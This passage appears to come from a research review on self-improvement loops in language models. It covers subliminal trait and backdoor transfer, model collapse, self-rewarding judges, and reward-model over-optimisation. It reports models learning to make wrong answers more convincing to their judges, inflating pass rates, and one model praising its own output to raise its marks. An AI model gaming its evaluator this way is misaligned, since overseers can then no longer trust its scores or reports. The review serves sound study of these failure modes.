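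Amplification seems to require both continuing from the previous weights and training on a contrast with rejected answers. When Roe and colleagues ran the document training without restarts, they found no amplification. Document training imitates what the last model already does, while preference training rewards moving further away from the rejected answers. Preference training produced reliable growth even when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles back instead of the initial one.

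Amplification usually damaged the model as well. In the supervised and document runs, coherence scores dropped sharply, and one very "lucky" model answered almost entirely in emojis, which someone would probably notice. Drift in the preference-trained models would be easier to miss, because they mostly kept high coherence scores, although their sentences became much shorter. Roe and colleagues suggest limiting the number of preference cycles between restarts. Restarting discards any improvements the earlier rounds made to the weights, and iterated reward modelling involves the same trade-off.

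This evidence bears on evaluators only indirectly. The preference runs always favoured the newest model's answer, which is something like an evaluator with a fixed rule, but they had no judge that read the answers and made mistakes. Roe and colleagues also did not test whether a model that grades badly produces a successor that grades badly in the same way. The supervised runs included a 70-billion-parameter model, but the preference runs all used a 4-billion-parameter model, and the training sets were small. Still, the results count against the assumption that any flaw in such a loop must grow from round to round. In the model above, imitation seems to correspond to h at or slightly below 1, and continued preference training to a new push in the same direction every round.

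### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A reviewer could have spotted most of those traits by reading the training data. In *subliminal learning*, however, a model picks up a trait from a teacher model's outputs that have no visible connection to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) follow the standard procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They tell the teacher that it loves a certain animal and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else, fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences, and ask the student about its favourite animal. In one setup, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

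The first explanation for this assumed that teacher and student start with the same weights. Under suitable conditions, training the student on the teacher's outputs then moves its weights toward the teacher's. The numbers carry traces of every difference between the teacher and the shared starting model, including the teacher's preference for a particular animal. Improvement loops often have this shared starting point, since each generation usually descends from the last.

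Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it a fragile product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small correction to them. In their tests, the effect was strongest for corrections of medium size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the standing instruction from its training did so in only 12.9% without it.

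Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when training all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M. They also found it between models that did not share a starting point, though it was usually much weaker. They counted how often a student ended up with a stronger preference than every student in a control group. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of runs passed this test, with a median increase of 35 percentage points among those that did. When the two differed in both their initial weights and the order of their training data, 19% passed, and the median increase was 0.8 points, though some increases were large, including one of 61 points.

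Another attempt at transfer between different models failed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports tests in both directions between models from the openly available OLMo and Qwen families, using preferences for cats, dogs and tigers. None of the six combinations clearly increased the student's preference for the animal, and in several it fell. Whether transfer works may depend on the pair of models. Tang and colleagues found pairs in which it was strong in one direction and weak in the other.

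Tang and colleagues' experiments also give a reason not to rely too heavily on using different models. In a second method, the student writes the text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Developers commonly use this method to train smaller models from larger ones. The teacher's preference passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In a comparison of small Pythia models, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. Part of the reason is that the probabilities cover words that never appear in the text. When the researchers removed animal names from the calculation, transfer dropped sharply.

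Filtering the data is difficult because the signal can be spread across many sequences. In one experiment, Tang and colleagues kept only the frequencies with which a biased teacher used each number and drew random sequences from them, so a reviewer would have found no suspicious patterns in individual sequences. These sequences still produced between 40% and 92% of the original effect in three Pythia variants, and between 5% and 36% in four OLMo models.

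The effect extends from harmless traits, such as a preference for wolves, to more useful and more dangerous ones. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of learned skills and of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. One student's score at counting letters rose from about 27% to 60% after training on unrelated data. Copying was imperfect, however, and students always performed worse than their teacher at predicting the outputs of a small random network.

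*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that a hidden trait fades slowly over a long chain of models, as imperfect copying would suggest. In three chains, 55.6% of the first generation's answers showed the trait, compared with 21.1% of the tenth generation's. That is an average relative decline of about 10% per generation, though more of the loss came early. The original model, which did not have the trait, showed it in none of 300 answers.

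The trait also faded more slowly inside the models than in their answers. The study searched the answers for keywords and used a probe to measure internal activity associated with the trait. Relative to the teacher, the keyword rate fell by 0.34 between the first and tenth generations, while the probe reading fell by 0.11 to 0.18, depending on the layer. Someone who audits only the answers could therefore conclude that a trait has mostly gone when much of it remains. The probe result is a reason to check whether the trait would return, though it does not show that it would.

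In an improvement loop, a judge's preferences could pass to its successors in the same way, through training data that look clean. None of these experiments tests this directly, because they measure what models write rather than how they grade. Finding the same flaw in several generations would not prove that one model passed it to another. Gong and colleagues point out that similar failures in related systems may have a common cause, such as the same faulty source in all their training data. Proving that the flaw was passed on requires a record of where the data came from and separate tests of the descendants.

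### Model collapse and outside data

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines *model collapse* as the decline of generative models as developers train each new generation on more and more AI-generated data. According to a summary in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), the original work on language and image models found two stages. First, errors build up and the model drifts away from the true distribution of the data. Later, rare events permanently disappear from its output.

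A blog post, *When AI Builds Itself*, gives a toy version in a few lines of code. It draws 60 numbers from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then uses the sample's average and variance to define the bell curve for the next 60 numbers. As calculated here, the sample variance is on average 59/60 of the variance of the curve the sample was drawn from. After 40 generations, the expected variance has fallen to (59/60)⁴⁰, or about 0.51, and the average is typically about 0.7 away from its true value. The simulation has no judge and no consistent bias in the average, but nothing corrects its chance errors, as in the case h = 1.

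Now suppose that 6 of the 60 numbers in every generation come from the true curve. By the same arithmetic, the expected variance settles at about 0.92 and the average typically stays within about 0.3 of the truth. Chance errors still occur, but the 6 true numbers pull the curve part of the way back each round.

Developers need not collect new data in every round to get some of this protection. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares loops in which each generation's output replaces the earlier data with loops in which the data accumulate, and argues that accumulation avoids collapse and doesn't merely postpone it. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each round estimates an average from all the data it has, and every new batch brings a chance error with a variance of 1. If each batch replaces the last, the errors add up to a variance of 10 after ten rounds and 100 after 100. If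 the earlier batches stay, the batch from round k makes up only 1/k of the data, so its error contributes only 1/k² to the variance. After ten rounds the total is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100 ≈ 1.55

and however many rounds follow, it never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its name from this sum and extends the result to other statistical models.

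Accumulation works less well against a bias. In the same example, suppose that the first batch is real and that every artificial batch adds a bias of d. Round k then shifts the estimate by d/k, and the total shift is 1.9d after ten rounds and 4.2d after 100. Replacement would give 9d and 99d, so accumulation still helps a lot. But the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has no upper limit, so the estimate keeps drifting for as long as the loop runs, though more and more slowly.

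Researchers disagree about how much real data is enough. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that collapse generally persists in a mixture unless the artificial share shrinks towards zero. *Position* (2025) argues in response that when data accumulate, the error does not grow without limit, even though the real share falls towards zero. The disagreement is partly about what to measure. *Strong Model Collapse* compares a mixture with the same amount of purely real data and finds a lasting penalty, while *Position* examines whether the error keeps growing. A penalty can last without growing indefinitely, like the deviation that settles at d/(1 − h). *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) lists other conditions that matter, including the quality of the first model, the share of real data that developers keep, and how the size of the training set changes. It adds that even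 accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

An alternative to adding real data is to have an evaluator check the artificial data. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on only 500 pictures of handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, a second model scored the generator's new pictures for realism, and only the best 10% for each digit went into the next training set. Quality collapsed without this filter, but with it the digits became much clearer. On a measure of distance from real pictures, where lower is better, the best version reached 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real pictures.

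The filter could help only because it had information the generator lacked. The strongest filter was trained on all 60,000 real pictures. Filters trained on fewer produced smaller gains, and with the weakest ones, progress stopped early or reversed. The same was true when Yi and colleagues retrained a small language model on its own news summaries. Keeping only the best eighth of the summaries raised quality for several rounds before it levelled off, while unfiltered training brought no clear gain. The filter compared each summary with a human-written one, so every round drew on reference answers from outside the model. A model that grades its own summaries without such references would have no comparable source of new information.

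Even a well-informed filter can narrow what the system produces. Yi and colleagues suspect that their filter rejected too many of the digit shapes that were harder to generate, which would limit variety even as each picture looked better. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) studies organisations that have little data and cannot share it. Each one keeps the artificial examples that resemble its own data. A perfect verifier could stabilise such training, but these local filters discard realistic examples that differ from the organisation's own, so the selection meant to prevent collapse speeds up the loss of variety.

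## Systems that grade their own work

Models trained on the grades they give their own answers have improved, at least for a few rounds, according to outside judges as well as themselves. It is not obvious what a model could learn from these grades, since the same weights produce both the answer and the grade.

### Self-rewarding training

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known version in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They objected that the usual method freezes the reward model, so it can't improve as the language model does. They therefore had one model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, both write answers and grade them. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. A model had written the grading examples, but the researchers kept only those whose rankings matched human rankings.

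In each round, a separate fixed model writes new prompts, and the current model writes four answers to each. The current model then grades every answer out of 5, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It grades each answer three times and averages the marks. The answers with the highest and lowest average marks form a preference pair, unless they tie, and DPO trains the model on these pairs. The resulting model writes and grades the answers in the next round.

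Over two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and favoured the later versions. The model improved little at mathematics. Its answers had also more than doubled in length, and model judges tend to overrate long answers, so some of the gain in win rate may come from longer answers rather than better ones.

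The judge seemed to improve as well, although the rounds added no new grading examples. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%. But it had most of its skill before the self-rewarding rounds began. A comparable model that hadn't been trained on the grading examples, which were filtered using people's rankings, agreed with people 65.1% of the time. Training on those examples added 13.6 points, and the two self-rewarding rounds added 3. The test used answers written by people, so it gives little indication of whether the model got better at grading its own. Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary and expected the gains to level off.

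Later work tried to fix the weaknesses of earlier methods. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), for example, the model judges each step of a mathematical solution instead of the whole answer.

### Judging the judgements

This loop does not directly train the judge. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a meta-judge, a third role in which the same model judges its own judgements.

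The model writes seven answers to each prompt and grades each answer 11 times. The method picks preference pairs of answers by their average marks, much as before, but among answers with similarly high marks it prefers the shortest, to stop answers from getting longer. To train the model as a judge, the method takes the answer whose 11 marks vary most. The model compares the judgements of that answer two at a time, in both orders, to decide which applies the grading instructions more accurately. The results give each judgement an Elo rating, like a chess player's. The judgements with the highest and lowest ratings form another preference pair, and DPO trains the model on both kinds of pair.

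Four rounds of training raised Llama 3 8B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-rewarding with the same length control reached 35.5%. There is less evidence that the judge improved. On 170 pairs of answers, its agreement with GPT-4 rose from 56.0% to 57.4%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Its agreement with human rankings rose at first, but not lastingly.

The meta-judge also had no outside standard for a correct judgement, and it soon developed a bias of its own. It chose the judgement with the higher mark in 63% of comparisons in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on these choices raised the judge's average mark from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. The meta-judge also increasingly favoured whichever judgement came first. The last two of the four rounds trained the model only to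 answer, not to judge.

*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys the work since then. In one method, several models score judgements and discard the unreliable ones, and its developers report a gain of over 15% in precision on a benchmark for judges. Another study, on bias, found that position bias fell only modestly when a model judged other judgements. The survey lists biases shared by models as an unsolved problem. Another layer of judging by the same model would presumably have the same biases.

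### When confidence serves as the reward

Much recent research uses a simpler reward than a written verdict. In majority voting, a model answers a question many times, and training treats its most common answer as correct. Other methods reward answers that the model considers highly probable. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for training on a reward of this second kind, but not for training on the verdicts of a model that reads and grades answers.

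*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares many of these methods and concludes that they all sharpen the model's existing preferences, making likely answers more likely.

Sharpening can help a lot at first. Suppose a model answers each of 70 questions correctly 60% of the time and each of another 30 correctly 30% of the time, and always makes the same mistake when it gets a given question wrong. Its accuracy is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51%. If training makes the model always give its most common answer to each question, accuracy rises to 70%. But the model now never solves the other 30 questions, which it used to get right 30% of the time.

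In this example accuracy levels off. In the experiments by He and colleagues it rose and then fell, while the model's own reward kept climbing. The timing of this collapse depended mainly on how well the initial model's confidence matched correctness, and little on the method. Very small training sets avoided the collapse, even when the majority answer to every question was wrong at the start. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the collapse to training on one question changing the answers to others, and derives a threshold for the size of the training set. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) finds that when a model also writes the questions, the rate at which bad data get through the filter on those questions determines whether training collapses.

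Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) examined how the errors reinforce themselves in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*. They use three measures, all of which require the true answers and so serve only for diagnosis:

- Noise is the average distance between the reward an answer gets and the reward it should get, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
- Self-bias is 1 minus the average distance between the reward used in training and the reward that the model's own answers alone would imply. A model that learns from its own majority vote has a self-bias of exactly 1.
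- The third measure shows whether errors lean towards over-reward. It divides the total reward withheld from correct answers by the total given to wrong ones, then subtracts the value this ratio would have if errors hit correct and wrong answers equally often. A negative result means over-reward.

Suppose five of ten answers are correct, and a judge rejects one correct answer and accepts four wrong ones. Five of the ten rewards are wrong, so noise is 0.5. The ratio of withheld to undeserved rewards is 1/4. If errors were spread evenly, the ratio would be 1, so the third measure is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, a strong lean towards over-reward.

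Majority voting is most harmful when the model is confidently wrong. For example, six of ten answers might make the same mistake, while three are correct and one makes a different mistake. Majority voting gives the six a reward of 1 and the others 0, so nine of the ten rewards are wrong. A softer rule, which rewards each answer by its share of the votes, gives the six 0.6 each, the three correct answers 0.3 each and the last one 0.1. This reduces the average error in the rewards from 0.9 to 0.58, but the most common mistake still gets the highest reward.

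To separate the effects, Tan and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic, starting with correct rewards and corrupting them in controlled ways. More noise slowed learning, lowered the final accuracy and eventually caused collapse. At the same noise level, over-reward (rewarding wrong answers) did more harm than under-reward (withholding rewards from correct ones), because it pushes the model in the wrong direction rather than weakening a useful push. Self-bias reinforced the answer the model already gave most often, which helped when that answer was right and hurt when it was wrong.

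Their remedy trains two models together and pools their answers. If one model gives a wrong answer five times out of eight and the correct one three times, its own vote rewards the mistake. But if the other gives the correct answer six times and the same wrong one twice, the pooled vote favours the correct answer nine to seven. When confidence in the pooled vote is lower, the method relies more on the soft rule and trains on fewer of the majority's answers. The models learn from different questions, which helps keep their mistakes different. Finally, the method merges the two models into one.

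Tan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an openly available mathematics model, with six sets of competition-style problems:

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| The model's verdict on each answer | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote of one model | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Best earlier self-rewarding method | 35.3% | 51.2% |
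| Pooled vote of two models | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| True answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

Training with the pooled vote worked almost as well as training with true answers. But given eight attempts, the original model already solved more problems than any of the self-rewarded ones (last column). Training made the model more reliable on problems it could sometimes solve, as in the sharpening example, but did not extend the range of problems it could solve. Training with true answers barely extended that range either, so this limit may be partly due to the training method.

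The model's own verdicts, which are closest to what Yuan and colleagues used, cut accuracy by about half.

### Errors that convince the judge

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) gives one explanation of how such verdicts fail. The experiments used models from the Qwen3 family and 128 questions from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school mathematics word problems. A model wrote four answers to each question, judged which were correct without seeing the true answers, and was then trained with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted. The model went through this process twice.

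Zhou deliberately made the task hard by switching off the model's extended reasoning and requiring a short answer in a fixed format. This kept accuracy low on problems the model could otherwise mostly solve. A hidden program audited the final answers by comparing them with the true ones, and its results never reached the model or the judge.

On 1,319 test questions, the 4-billion-parameter model's judge accepted 72% of its answers before training and 94% after, but actual accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded the model for matching the true answers, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's pass rate hardly changed. The training algorithm was the same in both cases, so the inflated pass rate came from the judge's rewards.

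The wrong answers had become more convincing. Zhou also had the original judge, whose weights training had not changed, grade them, and its acceptance rate rose from 65% to 89%. That rise cannot be due to the judge becoming more lenient. The answers were also shorter on average, so the model had not just learned to pad them. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains models to predict how software environments will respond, describes a cruder trick, in which a model raises its marks by praising its own output. Its developers base part of the reward on a rule-based check, which gives no credit for praise. Such a rule would not detect a neat but incorrect calculation unless it also checked the arithmetic.

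#### How large the inflation can get

Let EM be the share of answers that exactly match the true ones, FPR the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FNR the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge's pass rate is then

p = EM × (1 − FNR) + (1 − EM) × FPR

Subtracting EM gives the amount by which the judge overstates accuracy:

p − EM = (1 − EM) × FPR − EM × FNR

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the wrong ones and rejects 3% of the correct ones. It accepts 720 wrong answers and 194 correct ones, so measured accuracy is 91.4% when true accuracy is 20%. The overstatement is 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.714, or 71.4 points.

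The false positive rate can't exceed 1 and the false negative rate can't be negative, so the overstatement is at most 1 minus the exact-match accuracy, or 80 points here. This bound must hold for any given set of answers, because no pass rate exceeds 100%, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The experiment tests whether accuracy stays constant during training and how close the overstatement comes to the bound. The overstatement reached 73.5 points, against a bound of 79.1.

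The same formula explains why the problem was small when the model could reason normally. Base accuracy was 83.6%, so the judge could overstate it by at most 16.4 points. It overstated it by 8.6 points, though that result comes from a single run. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy was 89.3% and the judge slightly understated it. A high score from a self-judge is therefore most suspect on tasks at the edge of a system's ability, where developers most want it to improve.

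Training did not always inflate the pass rate. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both author and judge, the rate rose clearly in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

#### Why other judges accepted the same errors

An error that exploited a quirk of one model should fail with another. Zhou had other models grade the same answers, without training against them. In one run on the full test set, they accepted these shares of the wrong answers:

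| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

The 55% comes from the panel's best run, and the average over all three was 65%. Zhou's explanation is that all these judges assess how plausible an answer looks, so an answer that looks right to one tends to look right to the others.

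A small example shows why adding judges helps less than expected. Suppose half of all wrong answers are convincing, and each of three judges accepts 90% of the convincing ones and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers overall. A panel that must be unanimous accepts 0.9³, or 73%, of the convincing ones and almost none of the rest, which comes to about 36% of all wrong answers. The panel would accept only 0.5³, or 12.5%, if the judges' errors were unrelated. If training raises the convincing share of wrong answers to 90%, the panel accepts about 66% of them.

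The shared standard is only part of the reason in Zhou's data. Each of the three judges accepted answers so often that 47% of the wrong ones would have passed even if the verdicts had been unrelated, and 55% actually passed. The judges were also limited to 256 tokens, which may have encouraged quick impressions over careful checking.

Training with the panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger Qwen model that had played no part in the training also rose, from 56% to 85%.

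#### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself and to reject the answer when uncertain did not fix this. On a sample of 128 questions, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and to accept the candidate's answer only if the two matched. The judge could still see the candidate's answer, but false acceptance fell to 1.2%.

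A judge that solves a problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its error rate. This judge solved 93% of the problems, so it should accept at most 7% of wrong answers, or 56 out of 800. At a false acceptance rate of 71.9%, it would accept 575, which means that either the shown answer had influenced its solution or it had not solved the problem first. At 1.2%, it would accept about 10, which is within the limit.

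The same principle worked during training. Zhou replaced the reward with the verdict of a judge that solved each problem without seeing the candidate. In three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented false progress, but accuracy stayed flat. The experiment could hardly have shown much learning, since it had only two rounds of 128 questions.

The remedy also had an advantage that a real self-improvement loop might lack. The model got about 20% of the problems right as an author, under the restricted format, but 93% as a solver, so comparing the two solutions was close to marking with an answer key. If a system already answers as well as it can, its second solution will be no better than its first and may well repeat the same mistake. Zhou's tests on programming problems support this concern. When an 8-billion-parameter judge picked its favourite from 16 candidate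 programs, making it commit to its own solution first reduced its overstatement from 37.8 to 22.7 points. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, overstatement rose from 58.8 to 63.7 points.

The method also needs answers that a program or a judge can compare, such as solutions to an arithmetic problem, which all end in the same number if they are correct. Essays are harder to compare because two good ones may have little in common. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to grading criteria or tests beforehand, but leaves this for future work.

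### Preference for one's own answers

Researchers have often reported that model judges favour their own answers over those of other models, an effect known as self-preference. It is hard to measure because a stronger model's answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses three other models as reference judges to account for this. Suppose a judge gives its own answer 8 and a rival's 6, while the reference judges give them 7.5 and 6. Quality then accounts for 1.5 points of the difference, and self-preference for the remaining 0.5. The paper finds that the style of the answers and the data used in a judge's later training affect the bias. The reference judges may have biases of their own, which would make the correction less accurate.

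Poor judgement can also look like self-preference. A model that can't solve a problem is likely to write a wrong answer and then fail to recognise it as wrong, but it might have accepted the same mistake from anyone. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) test for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by comparing a judge's verdicts on its own wrong answers with its verdicts in cases where it could not be favouring itself. After this correction, only 51% of the examples from earlier findings remained statistically significant, but they account for 89.6% of the self-preference originally measured, so many of the excluded examples were weak.

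In self-rewarding training, a model wrote all the answers it compares, so a general preference for its own work doesn't affect how it ranks them. A preference for its most typical phrasing would still affect the ranking, because some answers would be more typical than others. General self-preference becomes a problem when a system has to choose between its own work and someone else's, such as a correction written by a person or another model.

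### When checking is easier than answering

Self-judgement can add information if a model is better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and as a judge it accepts 90% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 36 correct ones and 12 wrong ones, so 75% of the accepted answers are correct. Training on the accepted answers could improve the model without any outside labels. If the judge accepted correct and wrong answers equally often, the share would stay at 40%. After training, Zhou's judge accepted 97% of correct answers and 91% of wrong ones, so 21% of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 20% of all answers.

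Researchers call this advantage the generation-verification gap, where "generation" means producing an answer. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish three forms in *The Future of Facts*. A model may recognise a fact it can't recall, check a solution it can't find, or appreciate writing it can't match. The third is the hardest to measure, because there is no objective standard for good writing.

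The second has the clearest theoretical basis. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues that finding a proof requires discovering a chain of deductions, while checking it only requires testing whether each step follows. Another example is finding a round trip that visits each of 20 towns once, using only existing roads. There are up to 19!/2 possible routes, or about 6 × 10¹⁶, but checking a proposed route means looking up only 20 roads. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) shows, with a proof and an experiment on such routes, that a language model can learn to tell valid answers from invalid ones without becoming much better at producing valid ones.

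A judge may not carry out a check even when the check is easy. Zhou's judges could have solved most of the problems but still accepted wrong answers. He and colleagues did find that, on a task where checking is easier than solving, rewards from self-verification led to sustained improvement without the collapse they saw with confidence-based rewards. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

The advantage may also shrink as the system improves. *Variation in Verification* (2025) used GPT-4o as a fixed judge to filter the answers of weaker and stronger models. Filtering helped weak-to-medium models most, likely in part because stronger models make fewer mistakes and the ones they still make are harder to spot. In some comparisons, filtering widened the gap between a weaker model and a stronger one.

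Davidson and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence on how the gap between recognising and recalling a fact arises. They invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight openly available models on ten paraphrases of each. All eight learned to recognise the facts before they could recall them. For a time, a model could reliably say whether a proposed cure was correct but could rarely name the cure when asked. Further training on the same facts closed the gap in most cases. When the researchers trained the models on unrelated facts instead, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly. Self-grading might therefore help a model recover facts it has partly forgotten or strengthen facts it has only partly learned.

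The same pattern appeared in commercial models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Davidson and colleagues asked them about share index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither recall nor recognise the answers for obscure facts, could only recognise them for somewhat better-known facts, and could do both for the best-known facts. The researchers could not see the training data, so they inferred how often each kind of fact appeared in it.

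When the facts changed, the model failed to recognize that its old answer was wrong. After it had learned one cure, the researchers trained it on sentences that named a different one. When asked for the cure, it gave the new one, but as a judge it still accepted the old one too. Such a model could not use its own verdicts to filter outdated answers from its training data. The new sentences never stated that the old cure was wrong, and in practice new information rarely comes with an explicit correction.

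## Evaluators that are retrained or replaced along the way

A judge that never changes can fall behind the system it grades, so developers often retrain or replace it. This helps only if the new judge brings in information from outside the self-improvement loop, such as new human comparisons. A judge retrained only on the system's outputs and its own earlier judgements also changes every round, but it follows the system's changes and doesn't correct its errors.

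### Over-optimising a fixed reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model trained on human comparisons. That model only approximates human judgement, and the language model can learn to exploit differences between the two.

In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when language models are optimised against an imperfect evaluator. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, then optimised language models against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. This effect, called over-optimisation, was milder when the proxies were larger or trained on more comparisons.

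A made-up example shows how it can happen without a single wrong label. Let x be the length of an answer in hundreds of words, and let its true quality be q = 4x − x², which peaks at 200 words. The first model writes answers of 50 to 150 words. Longer answers are better in that range, and people judge them correctly. From their judgements, a simple reward model learns the straight line r = 2x + 0.75, which matches the true quality at both 50 and 150 words. Training then pushes the length up:

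| Length | Reward r | True quality q |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 2.75 | 3 |
| 200 words | 4.75 | 4 |
| 300 words | 6.75 | 3 |
| 400 words | 8.75 | 0 |

The reward model fails because training has moved the answers out of the range it learned from. One remedy is to ask people to compare the new, longer answers. Among answers of 350 to 450 words, they would prefer the shorter ones, and a reward model flexible enough to fit a curve could learn from the old and new labels together that quality rises with length and then falls. If the old reward model labelled the new answers instead, it would score the longer ones higher, and its successor would learn the same mistake. Retraining the reward model each round can therefore correct the mistake only if people label the new answers.

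### Fresh comparisons in every round

In iterated RLHF, developers repeatedly collect comparisons of the latest model's answers, retrain the reward model, and train the language model again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tests whether this removes over-optimisation or only postpones it.

They also used a gold reward model in place of people. It had 7 billion parameters, while the proxies had 70 or 160 million and the language model 410 million. In each of four rounds, the language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions and the gold model picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained a new proxy and optimised the language model against it for 6,000 steps. They ran almost every setting with eight random seeds and compared three design choices:

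| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons train the reward model | The latest round's, all rounds', or a sample of constant size | All rounds' comparisons worked best |
| Which reward model supplies the score | The latest, the average or minimum of all so far, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
| Where the language model starts | The base model, the last round's model, or a blend | The base model was most robust |

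The researchers used KL divergence to measure how far training had moved the language model's output probabilities from their starting values. In the first round, the gold score collapsed to below zero once the divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, models that restarted from the base model kept a positive gold score beyond that point. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

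The made-up example suggests why old comparisons still matter. A straight-line reward model trained only on the answers of 350 to 450 words would always score shorter answers higher. If the language model then restarted at 100 words, training would push it towards even shorter answers. Keeping the old comparisons prevents this, but training the reward model then takes more compute every round. Wolf and colleagues hoped to avoid the extra compute by combining reward models instead of data. With the small proxies, the combinations did no better than the latest reward model alone. With the larger ones, the average and the minimum came close to the results from pooled data by the fourth round.

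A better evaluator did not always repair a system that earlier rounds had damaged. When each round started from the previous round's language model, the model over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to a loss of variety in the model's answers, which gives reinforcement learning fewer distinct answers to select from. Blending the weights of earlier models gave steady improvement, but the worst runs did not recover. Restarting from the base model avoided the problem but, as in iterated fine-tuning, discarded earlier gains, which is a serious drawback for a self-improvement loop.

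Average scores also hid some of the remaining error. Wolf and colleagues compared the full spread of proxy and gold rewards and found that the mismatch grew again in every round, fastest in the first, as training moved the model further from its starting point. Optimisation favours the highest-scoring answers, so errors in their scores matter more than the average suggests.

The experiment used small models and ran for only four rounds. Its gold model was also much easier to work with than human judges, because it applied the same standard throughout. The results show that fresh labels can bring a reward model closer to its labeller, but not whether the labeller is right, because the experiment treated the gold model's judgements as correct, including any bias. In the simple model of inherited error, an unchanging outside labeller keeps h near 0, so the labeller's bias would neither fade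 nor compound.

### A bias that comes with better answers

Fresh labels can also miss a fault when the system being trained writes all the answers that people compare. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately created such a case. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer requests containing "can you" with either a good response that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt formed a preference pair.

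In 41.2% of the pairs, the preferred answer mentioned AI and the rejected one did not. The reverse was true of only 0.12%. The figures for human raters were similar, at 36.1% and 1.3%. But when two answers had similar content and differed mainly in whether they mentioned AI, GPT-4.1 preferred the one that didn't 79.4% of the time, so it did not favour the word itself.

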